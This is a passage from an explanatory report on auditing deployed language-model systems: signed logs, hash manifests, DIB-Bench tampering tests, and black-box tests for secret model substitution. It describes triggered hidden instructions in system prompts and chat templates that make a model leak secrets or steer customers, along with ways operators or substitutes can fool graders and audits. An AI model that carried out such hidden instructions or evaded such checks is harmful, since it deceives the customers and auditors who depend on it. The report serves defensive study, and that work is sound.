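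| Nakrani | One step towards a conclusion, such as a retrieval or a model's answer | In whatever details the recording code supplies | Nobody so far, though signatures for human reviewers are planned |

Of the three designs, only the one from Ojewale and colleagues centres on people's decisions. Managers use a command-line tool to record who approved a model or waived a rule, why, and within what limits. A stricter version of the format could require an approval entry before any deployment. This would help in a case like Grok's February instruction, which xAI blamed on an employee who changed the prompt without asking anyone. If the deployment software logged the change automatically, an investigator would find no approval beside it. This works only if the employee doesn't control the logging software and the company as a whole doesn't want to hide the change. The automatic entry also shows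 only that the deployment software reported a change. Linking that change to a customer's unsuitable loan takes further evidence, and Ojewale and colleagues concede that their trails show the sequence of events but not the causes.

In AuditWeave, Nakrani's library, each log entry links to the entries it relied on. A reviewer who doubts the chatbot's recommendation can trace it back to the model's answer, then to the retrieval step, and then to the rate sheet. The library can store a document's hash instead of the document itself, so the reviewer can confirm which version of the rate sheet the log refers to without the bank copying confidential files into the log. But this works only if the bank records honestly, as Nakrani assumes, because the bank could log the official rate sheet and give the model a different one.

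Signing entries before the system acts on them does not remove this assumption. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (Jamshidi, Nafi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that requires a signed manifest before a model may call an outside tool. The manifest names the model, the tool and the permitted scope, and the system refuses the call if the manifest is out of date or breaks a rule. In the paper's tests, the system rejected more than 98.7% of the faulty manifests. Insiders and fully compromised model servers are out of scope, so the design is not meant to stop an operator that writes a false model name into a well-formed manifest.

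### Signed false statements as evidence

None of these records reveals the hidden line, but a signed false record can be used as evidence against the operator once other evidence appears. Suppose the bank had signed, with each reply, a hash that it claimed was of its complete system prompt. An investigator who found the real prompt in a leaked file could hash it and show that the two values differ. The bank could not then deny making a claim about its prompt, or say that the customer invented the record.

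For this to work, the record must contain a statement about the configuration that could prove false. AEX is weak here because its effective-request commitment covers what Guan calls the final "publicly explainable" request, and Guan explicitly excludes private prompts from the claim. A bank accused over the hidden line in its prompt could argue that it never signed anything about private prompts, and the protocol's wording would give that argument some support.

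Other formats require the issuer to commit to more. Chueayen's proposed receipt must name the model, but it has no field for a system prompt and does not cover the text of the reply. It mainly records whether a request was allowed or blocked. The issuer may be a gateway that can identify only the model it requested, so a false name could be an honest mistake. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026), which proposes a way to check what customers pay for, requires the provider to register each deployment with separate hashes for the model's files, the tokenizer and the serving specification. Every receipt must match a registered deployment, so a provider that runs something else contradicts its registration. In addition to a signature, the design requires a zero-knowledge proof or evidence from a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated part of the machine. Tsyrulnikov's *Attested Inference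 Receipt (AIR)* (2026) also uses hardware evidence, which it combines with the model's identity and hashes of the input and output in one signed receipt.

Even when the contradiction is clear, the bank could defend itself by saying that the prompt in the leaked file was a draft that never went live. The investigator therefore has to show that the prompt was running when the customer got the answer. The date in the receipt does not prove this, because the bank chose it. If the bank had to send the hash of each receipt to an outside timestamping service, the investigator could at least establish the latest time the receipt could have been written.

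The bank could also blame a bug in its logging code, since a signature proves what the bank declared but not whether it meant to deceive. A bug could easily explain one false receipt, but it is much harder to blame for thousands over several months that all omit the same line favouring the same loan.

A third defence is that somebody stole the signing key. Chueayen warns that a key leaked years later casts doubt on older receipts, because the format gives no way to tell them from backdated forgeries. A public log of receipts kept by somebody else would also help here, since a forger cannot insert an entry into last year's log.

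How much a signature deters depends on the chance of exposure. Suppose that steering customers earns the bank €200,000. If it is caught with an unsigned log, it can blame poor record-keeping and loses €1 million. If it is caught with thousands of false signed statements, it loses €5 million. Cheating then pays if the chance of getting caught is below 20% without signatures, or below 4% with them. Signing raises the penalty in this example but does not change the chance of exposure, so it does little to deter a bank that is confident nobody will ever see its prompt.

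Guan suggests pairing AEX with tests of how a model behaves. An auditor could then use the signature to show that the issuer signed an exchange and is responsible for it, and use the tests to check whether the response looks like the work of the model it names. To detect a hidden instruction that favours one loan, the auditor would have to test the recommendations for bias, because the model itself may be the right one.

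### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act's logging duty does not require proof that the logged configuration was the one that ran. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article does not mention signatures, hash chains or any check that an entry was true when the system wrote it. Its only detailed list of what to log applies to certain biometric systems and covers the times of use, the reference database, the matching input data and the people who verified the results. The duty does not apply yet. A 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, starts it on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex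 I. Systems on the market before those dates come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, except that systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Technical standards could later require stronger logs, but according to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline*, updated in October 2026, only a standard on quality management had appeared by then. The amended Act allows fines when an operator under the supervision of the EU's AI Office gives that office incorrect or misleading information in reply to a request, so such an operator could be fined for handing over a false log if the office discovers that the log is false.

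## DIB-Bench: an experiment with six kinds of deployment tampering

*AEX* ties a reply to a request but does not establish which model and prompt produced the reply. One way to check that is to test how the system behaves. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, by Su, Xiang and colleagues at the University of Connecticut (October 2026), measured how much these tests can miss. The researchers tampered with working AI systems in six ways, scored the answers with several automatic graders, and compared hashes of each system's components with those of the declared set-up. The graders accepted most answers from the tampered systems, while the hash comparison flagged every tampered system. But the researchers did the hashing themselves, and an auditor who suspects an operator would usually have to get the hashes from that operator.

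### Six components and two kinds of check

DIB-Bench is named after "deployment-integrity blindness", which occurs when an evaluation passes a system whose set-up differs from the declared one. The benchmark splits a system into six components, and each tampered system differs from the declared one in exactly one component.

| Component | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|
| Model and tokenizer | Swapped the declared model for another |
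| System prompt | Added an unauthorised instruction |
| Tool descriptions and routing | Made a restricted tool look safe |
| Retrieval rules and documents | Added text meant to override the system's instructions |
| Runtime dependencies | Changed the description of the software the system runs on |
| Post-processor | Altered the text after the model had written it |

The six kinds of tampering, plus an untouched system for comparison, made seven conditions. The researchers tested each condition on 120 synthetic tasks of five types: answering questions about supplied facts, allowing or denying something under a policy, choosing a tool, refusing to leak a secret, and responding to canary probes, which are inputs planted to expose tampering. They repeated the tests for three pairs of declared and substituted models, with three random seeds per pair, for a total of 7,560 scored examples. In two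 pairs, a smaller Qwen2.5 model replaced a larger one (7 billion parameters instead of 14 billion, and 1.5 billion instead of 7 billion). In the third, Qwen2.5-7B replaced Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size from a different developer.

The first check scored only the outputs. One grader applied fixed rules, and two others were language models: Qwen3-8B, which the team ran locally, and GPT-5-nano, a small commercial model from OpenAI.

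The second check compared two manifests, lists with one SHA-256 hash for each component. One manifest described the declared system and the other described the system that ran. Writing cₖ for component k of the declared configuration and c′ₖ for the same component of the served one, a system passes if

H(cₖ) = H(c′ₖ) for all six components

This goes further than the hash check on a log, because the served configuration c′ now appears in the test.

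### What the graders accepted

The table gives the percentage of answers that each grader accepted. The last row is the percentage for the untouched system minus the average for the tampered systems.

| Condition | Fixed rules | Qwen3-8B judge | GPT-5-nano judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 97.6 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| Model substitution | 95.2 | 92.9 | 98.6 |
| System prompt | 95.3 | 99.4 | 99.4 |
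| Tools | 92.7 | 93.4 | 95.0 |
| Retrieval | 89.0 | 87.7 | 94.6 |
| Dependencies | 97.4 | 99.9 | 99.7 |
| Post-processing | 61.9 | 62.3 | 77.4 |
| Average of the six tampers | 88.6 | 89.3 | 94.1 |
| Gap to the untouched system | 9.0 | 10.6 | 5.6 |

GPT-5-nano, the judge, accepted 99.4% of the answers produced under an altered system prompt and 99.7% of those from the untouched system. The statistical uncertainty on the figures for tampered systems is up to 2.9 points, so an auditor could not use the judge's acceptance rate to tell that the prompt had changed. Model substitution was nearly as hard to detect.

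Su and colleagues say acceptance rose because a judge grades whether an answer is good, and most of the tampers left most answers correct. Suppose a customer asks the mortgage chatbot which documents to bring, and a cheaper model gives the right list in an untidy format. A rigid rule may reject the answer for its format, but a capable judge accepts it because the list is right, even though the format was the only visible sign of the cheaper model. The team's strict rules, which penalised format errors, accepted only 72.4% of answers after a model substitution.

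The paper's headline claim that stronger judges are blinder overstates these figures. The judges also accepted more answers from the untouched system, and an auditor can detect tampering only if acceptance rates differ between the untouched and tampered systems. That difference was slightly larger for Qwen3-8B than for the fixed rules, and only GPT-5-nano's was smaller. Nearly half of GPT-5-nano's rise in acceptance over the rules comes from post-processing. The explanation about correct answers fits poorly there, because the fixed rules rejected every post-processed answer on the secret and canary tasks, so the tampering had evidently spoiled those answers. The team ran GPT-5-nano at its lowest reasoning setting, so it may have overlooked faults that a more careful judge would catch.

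Telling the judge, GPT-5-nano, to flag signs that a system was deviating from its declared policy did not help either. It flagged 54.0% of answers from the untouched system and 52.6% of answers from the system with an altered prompt.

Stricter rules caught more tampering. If a system needs 80% of its answers accepted to pass, the untouched system passes with 85.4%, and three of the six tampered versions fail, namely those with model substitution, retrieval and post-processing. The version with an altered prompt still passes with 81.9%. Raising the pass mark to 90% rejects all six tampered versions, but it also rejects the untouched system. An auditor would also need to know the untouched system's score to choose a sensible pass mark, and measuring that score requires a trusted copy.

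### Tests find what they probe

The graders detected tampering better when a task used the altered component. Under the fixed rules, acceptance after the tool tamper fell to 64% on tasks about choosing a tool and stayed near 100% on most others. The size of the model swap also mattered. The rules accepted every answer when the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model replaced the 14-billion one, but only 85.6% when the 1.5-billion model replaced the 7-billion one (38.3% under strict rules). In the Llama pair, the substitute scored higher than the declared model, 100% against 92.8%, so a customer watching for a drop in quality would have seen an improvement.

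Tampering barely changed the average scores on two public benchmarks. On BFCL, which tests whether a model calls software functions correctly, the untouched system scored 100% and the tampered ones averaged 99.9%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the untouched system scored 27.7% and the tampered ones averaged 27.6%. Swapping in a much weaker model was easier to see on AgentDojo, a test of multi-step agents, where success fell from 43.8% to 25.0%, although the team ran only 16 of its tasks.

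The team also tried fingerprinting, which identifies a model by its characteristic answers to chosen questions. With 40 questions, it identified the correct model out of three 76.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance. The other five kinds of tampering don't change the model, so even a perfect model fingerprint would miss them.

All the declared and substituted models had between 1.5 and 20 billion parameters, and the main tasks were synthetic, so the exact rates may not carry over to large commercial systems. But a case from production shows the same weakness in a much larger system. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a line that the company added to the system prompt of its coding tool on 16 April 2026 to make replies shorter. Several weeks of internal testing had found no regressions. After users complained about quality, Anthropic removed prompt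 lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop. The company removed the new line on 20 April. An outside auditor looking for an undeclared line would have less information than Anthropic's testers, who knew exactly which line was new.

### Output shift and sample size

Su and colleagues also prove a limit on what any test of outputs can achieve. Let A be the declared system, B the tampered one, and 𝒟 the mix of questions from which the auditor draws. For a question x, A(x) and B(x) are probability distributions over possible replies, since a model may answer the same question in different ways. The total variation distance measures how far apart two distributions are:

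TV(P, Q) = ½ Σₒ |P(o) − Q(o)|

where the sum runs over all possible replies o. Suppose the honest chatbot answers a certain question by recommending the variable-rate loan 50% of the time and the fixed-rate loan otherwise, and a tampered one recommends the variable-rate loan 60% of the time. The distance is ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. Averaging over the auditor's questions gives the output shift:

ε = E[TV(A(x), B(x))], with x drawn from 𝒟

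The first part of the theorem concerns a test that uses N independently drawn questions and then flags the system or clears it:

|Pr(flag B) − Pr(flag A)| ≤ Nε

The left side is the test's advantage, the difference between its detection rate and its false-alarm rate. With a shift of 0.0001 and 1,000 questions, the advantage is at most 1,000 × 0.0001 = 0.1. A test that wrongly flags the honest system 5% of the time would then catch the tampered one at most 15% of the time. The proof relies on the distance between N independent samples being at most N times the distance between single ones. If ε is zero, the advantage is zero for any number of questions. The limit applies to rules, judges and fingerprints because they all work from the same questions and replies. It stops being informative once Nε reaches 1, which happens here at 10,000 questions.

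The second part guarantees that some test can detect any shift above zero, with an error rate of at most δ, if

N ≥ (2/ε²) ln(2/δ)

For a shift of 0.0001 and an error rate of 5%, this comes to about 740 million questions. The true requirement can be far lower, depending on how the tampering spreads the shift. Standard results that Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing*, restate put the number of samples at roughly 1/d², where d² = Σₒ (√P(o) − √Q(o))² is the squared Hellinger distance. Two versions of the mortgage chatbot with the same shift of 0.0001 show the difference:

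- One question in 10,000 gets a reply that the honest chatbot would never give. Here d² is about ε, and 23,000 questions give the auditor a 90% chance of seeing at least one such reply.
- The hidden line raises the share of variable-rate recommendations from 50% to 50.01%. Here d² is about ε², and the auditor needs about 270 million questions to bring both the false-alarm rate and the miss rate down to 5%.

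A bank would gain little from such a small nudge. If it raised the share from 50% to 60%, an auditor could reach the same error rates with about 270 questions. But the proof assumes the auditor counts whichever event differs most between the two systems. An auditor who has never seen the tampered system might not know which event that is, and might count spelling mistakes instead of loan recommendations.

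The theorem covers only an auditor who draws questions at random from a fixed mix. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) gives a similar limit for an auditor who chooses each question based on earlier answers. If a share ε of inputs triggers the bad behaviour and the auditor has m queries, the chance of detection is at most mε. Liu separately shows the same scaling in *Behavior-Only Deployment Certification Requires Bridge Assumptions*, where an evaluator who reaches the bad inputs with probability ε needs on the order of 1/ε trials for reliable detection.

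### Harm that ordinary questions do not reveal

The shift ε depends on the questions, because a system can behave identically on everything the auditor asks and differently elsewhere. DIB-Bench included such a system, with an extra instruction in its system prompt that took effect only when a certain trigger appeared in the user's input. On the ordinary tasks, which never contained the trigger, the altered Qwen2.5-7B system always made the same decisions as the unaltered one. On 58 separate inputs that did contain it, 81% of the outputs were harmful, meaning they leaked a secret or broke the system's policy. The hash comparison detected the altered prompt without querying the system.

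The harm rate on triggered inputs was 48% for Llama-3.1-8B and 100% for Qwen2.5-14B. Su and colleagues conclude that more capable models carry out a hidden instruction more reliably, but three models from two families are weak evidence for a trend.

The team also treats this test as a case of zero shift, which no number of ordinary questions could expose. This claim is a little too strong because the team compared decisions, such as allow or deny, while the theorem requires the full replies to have the same distribution. An extra instruction in the prompt might change the wording of ordinary replies without changing any decision, and comparing the wording might reveal it.

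The more useful a trigger is to the mortgage bank, the harder it is to hide, because it has to respond to something real customers often say. An auditor who never mentions first homes would miss a line that steers only customers who do, but an auditor who asks what real customers ask would activate it. A trigger meant for one particular person can respond to something much rarer.

### What the manifest covers

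In a second hidden test, the team put the same kind of triggered instruction into the chat template, which the manifest did not list. The system passed both checks because all six hashes matched and so did its decisions on ordinary inputs, yet 86% of its outputs on triggered inputs were harmful.

The hash comparison also failed to detect simpler changes. The team raised the temperature, a setting that controls the randomness of token choice, from 0 to 0.7, which changed a third of the outputs. Adding an instruction through the chat template changed 78% of outputs. Neither component was in the manifest, so the check passed every time. A hash detects changes only in the hashed data, so the manifest's coverage, meaning the list of components it hashes, matters as much as the hashes. Changes to the bank's stop rules or numerical precision would also go undetected if the manifest omitted them.

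To address this gap, Su and colleagues propose hashing the chat template or the fully resolved prompt. Hashing the resolved prompt would also cover text that fills blanks like the one in Grok's published template. But if the resolved prompt includes the date, its hash changes every day, so the auditor could not simply compare it with one approved value.

*KYA* (2026) describes a similar check for AI agents, which stores each approved version of an agent's definition and flags any later edit. It does not catch a provider changing the model behind the same name, a tool returning different data, or a change in the documents available for retrieval. The definition refers to the model, tools and documents by name, so it stays the same when they change.

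Wider coverage causes more false alarms. When the team reworded the system prompt without changing its meaning, no decision changed, but the hashes no longer matched. A minor software update had the same result. A bank that replaces its rate sheet every morning would produce a mismatch every morning unless it declared each new version. Su and colleagues accept these false alarms and recommend treating a mismatch as a change to review. Separate hashes make the review easier by identifying which component changed. But the reviewer cannot tell from a hash whether the new text is a reworded greeting or "Recommend the variable-rate loan", and so needs the bank to hand over the text.

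### Who measures the running system

The hash comparison scored perfectly because the researchers changed a listed component, hashed the result and compared it with the original hash, which made a mismatch certain. The trials confirm that the software works, much as Nakrani's trials did for hash chains.

The harder question is where the second manifest comes from. In DIB-Bench, the people who tampered with the system also measured it honestly, which an operator with something to hide would not do. The next example returns to the mortgage chatbot, now with a hidden line in its system prompt and invented hashes.

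| Component | Declared | Measured by an honest party | Reported by a dishonest bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and tokenizer | 3b70 | 3b70 | 3b70 |
| System prompt | 6c1d | a94e | 6c1d |
| Result of the comparison | | Fails | Passes |

The bank can do this without breaking SHA-256 by copying the declared value into the second manifest. The auditor then compares H(cₖ) with itself. The claim that hashes expose tampering that no output test can find therefore holds only if the measurer is honest. Su and colleagues acknowledge that their tampering conditions exclude an adversary who can forge the manifest.

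Comparing manifests is the stronger check only if the measurer is honest. Otherwise, a bank that supplies both manifests can easily make them match, whatever it runs. The outputs at least come from the system that answered the auditor's questions, so weak evidence from them can be more useful than a perfect match between hashes that the bank supplied itself.

Self-reported hashes still help detect accidental changes and tampering by an insider who cannot alter the measuring software. For example, an automatic comparison with the approved hash could have alerted xAI to Grok's February instruction.

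Network security faced this problem long before language models. Some office networks check a computer's software before letting it connect, and Salowey and Hanna (2012), in *The Network Endpoint Assessment (NEA) Asokan Attack Analysis*, concede that "it's easy for an endpoint to simply lie about its posture", meaning its security state. As a defence, they describe an external measurement agent, which is separate, hard-to-compromise hardware or software that reports what the computer has loaded. They treat everything between that agent and the checker as untrusted. They also analyse an attack in which an infected computer passes off a clean computer's report as its own. A bank could do the same by keeping one compliant server for the auditor to measure and answering customers from another, so an accurate measurement must also come from the machine that produced the reply.

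### Grading the hashes

Su and colleagues respond to the forgery problem with a descriptor for evaluation reports that lists each component's hash and how it was obtained, so readers can tell a measured value from one that is only asserted. The lowest grade is a hash that the operator declares itself, which is what DIB-Bench records. The next is signed build provenance, a record of how software was made. The highest is remote attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about what is running.

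For build provenance, the team points to SLSA, a framework that grades how well software producers protect their builds. According to SLSA's *Build* page, provenance at the first level helps prevent mistakes but is "trivial to bypass or forge". At the second level, a hosted build platform generates and signs the record. The third level requires a hardened platform that keeps its signing secrets away from the steps the producer controls. The bank could then forge the history of its chatbot software only with an exploit that is beyond most attackers.

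But even the third level describes how a package was built, not which package a server has loaded. The bank could have flawless provenance for model A and run something else. A system prompt that an employee types into a settings page may never pass through a build platform. Attestation is the only one of the three grades that concerns the running system.

Operators have so far published little that would earn even a low grade. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, examined nine companies that offer their own models through an API, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All nine give their models dated or versioned names, but none lets an outsider verify that the system behind the API is the one in the company's safety evaluation. The name returned with a reply is the operator's assertion, and it can stay the same while the model changes. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat", for example,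 covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reports the same gap in the public documentation of 13 model developers and hosting companies.

Abraham and Bucknall found the closest thing to a manifest at Replicate, a hosting company that identifies each deployed version by a hash of its content and keeps old versions available. They write that an evaluator who notes the hash can later verify that the served version is identical to the tested one. This holds if Replicate runs the version that the hash identifies, which a customer cannot observe through the API.

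Better evidence depends on the operator's cooperation. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 120 studies of the security of hosted models in *From Models to Services* and found that customers cannot on their own adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against the provider. If the operator refuses to take part, a customer can still send questions and study the answers.

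## Audits of model substitution from the outside

An auditor can test the claims in a log even if the operator wrote it. Suppose the mortgage bank's log lists model A and system prompt 7 for every conversation. An auditor who can run model A with that prompt on another machine can ask both systems the same questions and check whether the answers differ by more than chance would explain. The auditor can do this without the bank's cooperation or knowledge.

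Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, studied how well such black-box tests detect a substituted model. They framed the problem as a choice between two hypotheses. Let P_spec(y | x) be the probability that the advertised model gives reply y to question x, and P_actual(y | x) the same probability for the service under test:

H₀: P_actual(y | x) = P_spec(y | x) for every question x

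H₁: P_actual(y | x) ≠ P_spec(y | x) for some question x

A test either rejects H₀ or finds too little evidence to do so. Its power is the chance that it flags a dishonest operator, and its false-alarm rate is the chance that it flags an honest one.

### Checks that a compressed model passes

The simplest check is to ask the model what it is. An operator can defeat this by adding "You are LLaMA, an AI assistant developed by Meta AI" to the system prompt. Even without such a line, the models Cai and colleagues questioned reliably gave only their family and developer, not their size or precision.

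A classifier can learn to recognise a model's writing style. In earlier research, such classifiers distinguished different models about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models in the same series about 80% of the time. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish each of four models from its 8-bit version, using 10,000 answers from each version. Accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than chance.

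Benchmark scores hardly changed either. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%.

Requiring identical answers is too strict a test for model substitution. The team turned off random sampling and compared commercial services with its own copies of two models. Across 100 questions, the outputs never matched exactly. Small differences in hardware and software can change one token, after which the rest of the answer diverges.

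Auditors can detect much smaller changes to a model from its log probabilities, the scores it gives to possible tokens, than from its text. But the operator decides whether to return these scores, and in March 2025 Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock service did not. An operator could also return genuine scores only when it suspects an audit.

### Maximum mean discrepancy

A more general method compares two whole collections of answers. Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin introduced it for language models in 2024 as model equality testing, and Cai and colleagues adopted it. It uses a kernel k(x, x′), a function that scores how similar two answers are. For answers from two systems P and Q, the squared maximum mean discrepancy is

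MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where x and x′ come from P, and y and y′ from Q. The formula adds the average similarity within each system and subtracts twice the average similarity between them. If P and Q are the same, this comes to zero.

Suppose the auditor asks the mortgage chatbot one question and notes only which of two loans it recommends. The kernel is 1 if two answers name the same loan and 0 otherwise. Model A recommends the variable-rate loan 50% of the time, and a cheaper substitute does so 80% of the time. Two answers from model A agree with probability 0.50, two from the substitute with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and one from each with probability 0.50. So

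MMD² = 0.50 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18

The kernel in model equality testing instead counts the positions where two answers have the same token, so it responds to any difference in wording.

A finite sample gives a distance above zero even for two identical systems. To allow for this, the auditor pools the answers, shuffles the labels that show which system each came from, and computes the distance again. The auditor repeats this 1,000 times to estimate how large a distance chance alone produces. If at most 5% of the shuffles reach the observed distance, the test rejects H₀.

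### Mixing real and substitute answers

An operator can make detection harder by substituting only some of the answers. If it uses the advertised model with probability p and an alternative otherwise, the auditor sees a mixture:

P_mixed(y | x) = p · P_spec(y | x) + (1 − p) · P_alt(y | x)

For 10% substitution, p is 0.9. The mortgage chatbot then recommends the variable-rate loan with probability

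0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.53

When the operator substitutes another model for 10% of answers instead of all of them, the difference from model A shrinks from 30 percentage points to 3. The squared discrepancy falls from 0.18 to 0.0018 because it varies with the square of the substituted share. With false positive and false negative rates of 5% each, an auditor who knows model A's true rate needs about 25 answers to detect full substitution and about 3,000 to detect 10% substitution.

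Cai and colleagues measured this effect by mixing answers from 8-bit versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llama models into answers from the full models. When 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit versions, the test's detection rate had fallen to about 5%, the same rate at which it would flag an honest operator. For smaller models, the detection rate stayed below 20% even when every answer came from the 8-bit versions.

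### The shadow API audit

Cruder substitutions are easier to find. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, audited what they call shadow APIs, unofficial services that resell access to well-known models in countries where the developers don't offer it. They found that 187 academic papers had used 17 such services. They then tested eight models on each of three services, for a total of 24 endpoints (an endpoint is one model on one service).

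The audit mainly used LLMmap, which fingerprints a model and finds the closest match in a database of known models. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) matched a model other than the one advertised. Another three matched the advertised model, but the match was unusually weak.

Some of the mismatches look like cost-cutting. One service's GPT-4o-mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Others make less sense as fraud. Another service's GPT-4o-mini matched the larger GPT-4o, and one GPT-5-mini matched GPT-5, but a reseller would hardly save money by serving a more expensive model. At two services, GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a model with nine billion parameters, yet it scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on a mathematics competition. A model that small would normally do far worse, which suggests that the services mixed models or that the match was wrong.

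To measure LLMmap's error rates, Zhang and colleagues built three honest and three dishonest endpoints. LLMmap missed 5% of the dishonest cases and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest ones. At that 3% rate, it would wrongly flag fewer than one of the 24 commercial endpoints on average. But the team modelled its dishonest endpoints on substitutions that LLMmap had already reported, so the tool may do worse on others. The team treats a match as support for a model's identity, not as proof.

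A service can also match the claimed model and still perform much worse than the official API. Gemini-2.5-flash matched at all three services, but its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37% through each of them, compared with 83.8% through the official API. The team suspects that the services ran the right model with little or no reasoning. That would change the configuration but not the weights, which are what LLMmap tests.

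The audit is good evidence that some resellers don't deliver what they sell, but weak evidence about established companies, because 15 of the 17 services are run by individuals without transparent identities.

### API-TAIL and honest variation

Honest operators choose different temperatures, penalise repeated words or add a standard system prompt, and each choice shifts the model's answers. A test that compares an operator with one fixed reference may therefore flag harmless choices. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) addresses this by comparing the operator with a pool of acceptable set-ups.

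Their method also deals better with mixtures, because it looks for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write. The auditor needs a copy of that model. For each answer, the copy computes how surprising every token is, given the text before it. With sₜ for the surprise of token t (the negative logarithm of its probability), Hₜ for the surprise the model expects at that point and σₜ² for its variance, the answer's score is

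z = Σₜ (sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σₜ σₜ²)

Say an answer has a total surprise of 90 where the model expects 60, with a standard deviation of 8. Its score is 30/8 = 3.75. The audit then has three steps:

1. Choose the temperature at which the scores of all the answers add up as nearly as possible to zero. This absorbs changes that affect every answer, such as a higher temperature setting.
2. Count the answers that still score above 3.
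3. Flag the operator if the count is higher than the acceptable set-ups would normally produce. With 200 short answers from the Qwen model in the study, the limit was seven.

If the operator substitutes 10% of 200 answers, about 20 come from the other model, and the audit succeeds if at least eight stand out. Averaging over all 200 would make the substitution harder to detect.

The team collected 143,955 responses, including some from 26 endpoints that it classed as honest based on their documentation and a short test. None of these endpoints had a false-alarm rate above 6.9%. To measure power, the team mixed real answers from other models into answers from its own copy of the advertised model. The table gives the percentage of 200-request audits that detected 10% substitution.

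| Advertised model | Substitute | Short answers | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83 | 99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73 | 100 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, outside host | 33 | 69 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, developer's own platform | 42 | 0 |
| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100 | 100 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 99 | 100 |
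| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89 | 100 |

Power was at least 69% in 13 of the 16 cases. Model equality testing, adapted to the same pool of acceptable set-ups, detected none of the 10% substitutions the team tried it on. An API-TAIL audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and needed a few minutes on one graphics processor.

API-TAIL is least reliable when the substitute is the previous release of the same model. On longer answers, the test detected that release in 69% of audits when an outside company hosted it and in none when the developer did. Raising the share of substituted answers to 25% increased detection of the developer-hosted release to only 7%. A substitute's settings can therefore affect detection as much as its weights do.

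API-TAIL's pool of acceptable set-ups also deliberately includes compressed weights. It flagged three Qwen endpoints with 4-bit weights in at most 0.3% of audits. An auditor will probably need another test to detect whether the bank advertises 16-bit weights but serves 4-bit ones.

### Tool choices and reasoning summaries

*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) records which tools a model calls and ignores the wording of its answers. In one test, the model must schedule a team meeting and can choose among four calendar tools with different names and identical descriptions. Models' choices in such cases follow stable patterns. AgentProv runs each of 20 situations 50 times and compares the choices with those of a trusted copy of the model. It uses the kernel from the loan example, which is 1 for the same choice in the same situation and 0 otherwise.

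The method told apart the two models in all 630 pairs formed from 36 open models, and it never flagged a model as different from itself. A full audit takes 1,000 requests and costs less than a dollar.

AgentProv is poor at detecting a model substitution that affects only some requests. When GPT-4o-mini stood in for GPT-4o, AgentProv detected the substitution at 60% of requests but not at 50%. The measured distance was 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ with full substitution and 0.75 × 10⁻⁵ with none, which is sampling noise. If the distance above this noise grows with the square of the share of requests substituted, the total should be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ at 30% substitution, and the measured value was 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. A bank that could answer half its customers with a cheaper model would still save a lot, although Wang and colleagues argue that having to serve so many genuine answers limits what a dishonest operator can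 gain.

In October 2026, Zhang, Sun and colleagues, in *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, proposed marking the advertised model in advance. Their system, SUMMARK, uses the short summaries of reasoning that some services show beside an answer. The auditor assigns each model a secret set of words and trains a small add-on that makes the model use those words slightly more often in its summaries. To check a summary s, the auditor counts the words from model m's set and computes

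Z = (C(s) − μ) / σ

where C(s) is the count, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for genuine summaries of that length. If genuine summaries contain 55 such words on average, with a standard deviation of 5, a summary with 32 gets a score of −4.6 and fails.

With thresholds set for 1% false alarms, SUMMARK caught 97.5% to 100% of substitutions on average, depending on the subject. The main tests covered four models with at most seven billion parameters. Having another model rewrite the summaries in two languages lowered detection to 79%. In the worst case, a substitute that had learned to imitate marked summaries passed 63% of the time.

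SUMMARK is only partly an outside test because the operator has to install and use the add-on. It also verifies only the summary, so the bank could pass by having model A write the summary and a cheaper model write the answer.

### Hidden prompts that look like substitution

A hidden system prompt changes a model's answers without changing the model, so it can cause a false alarm in a test for substitution. To measure this, Wang and colleagues ran four tests on five open models, comparing each model with an added system prompt to the same model without one. One was the rank-based test from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), which checks whether the service's answers look typical among many answers from a trusted copy. The table shows how many of the five models each test wrongly flagged as substitutes.

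| Added system prompt | AgentProv | Adapted LLMmap | Model equality testing | Rank-based test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
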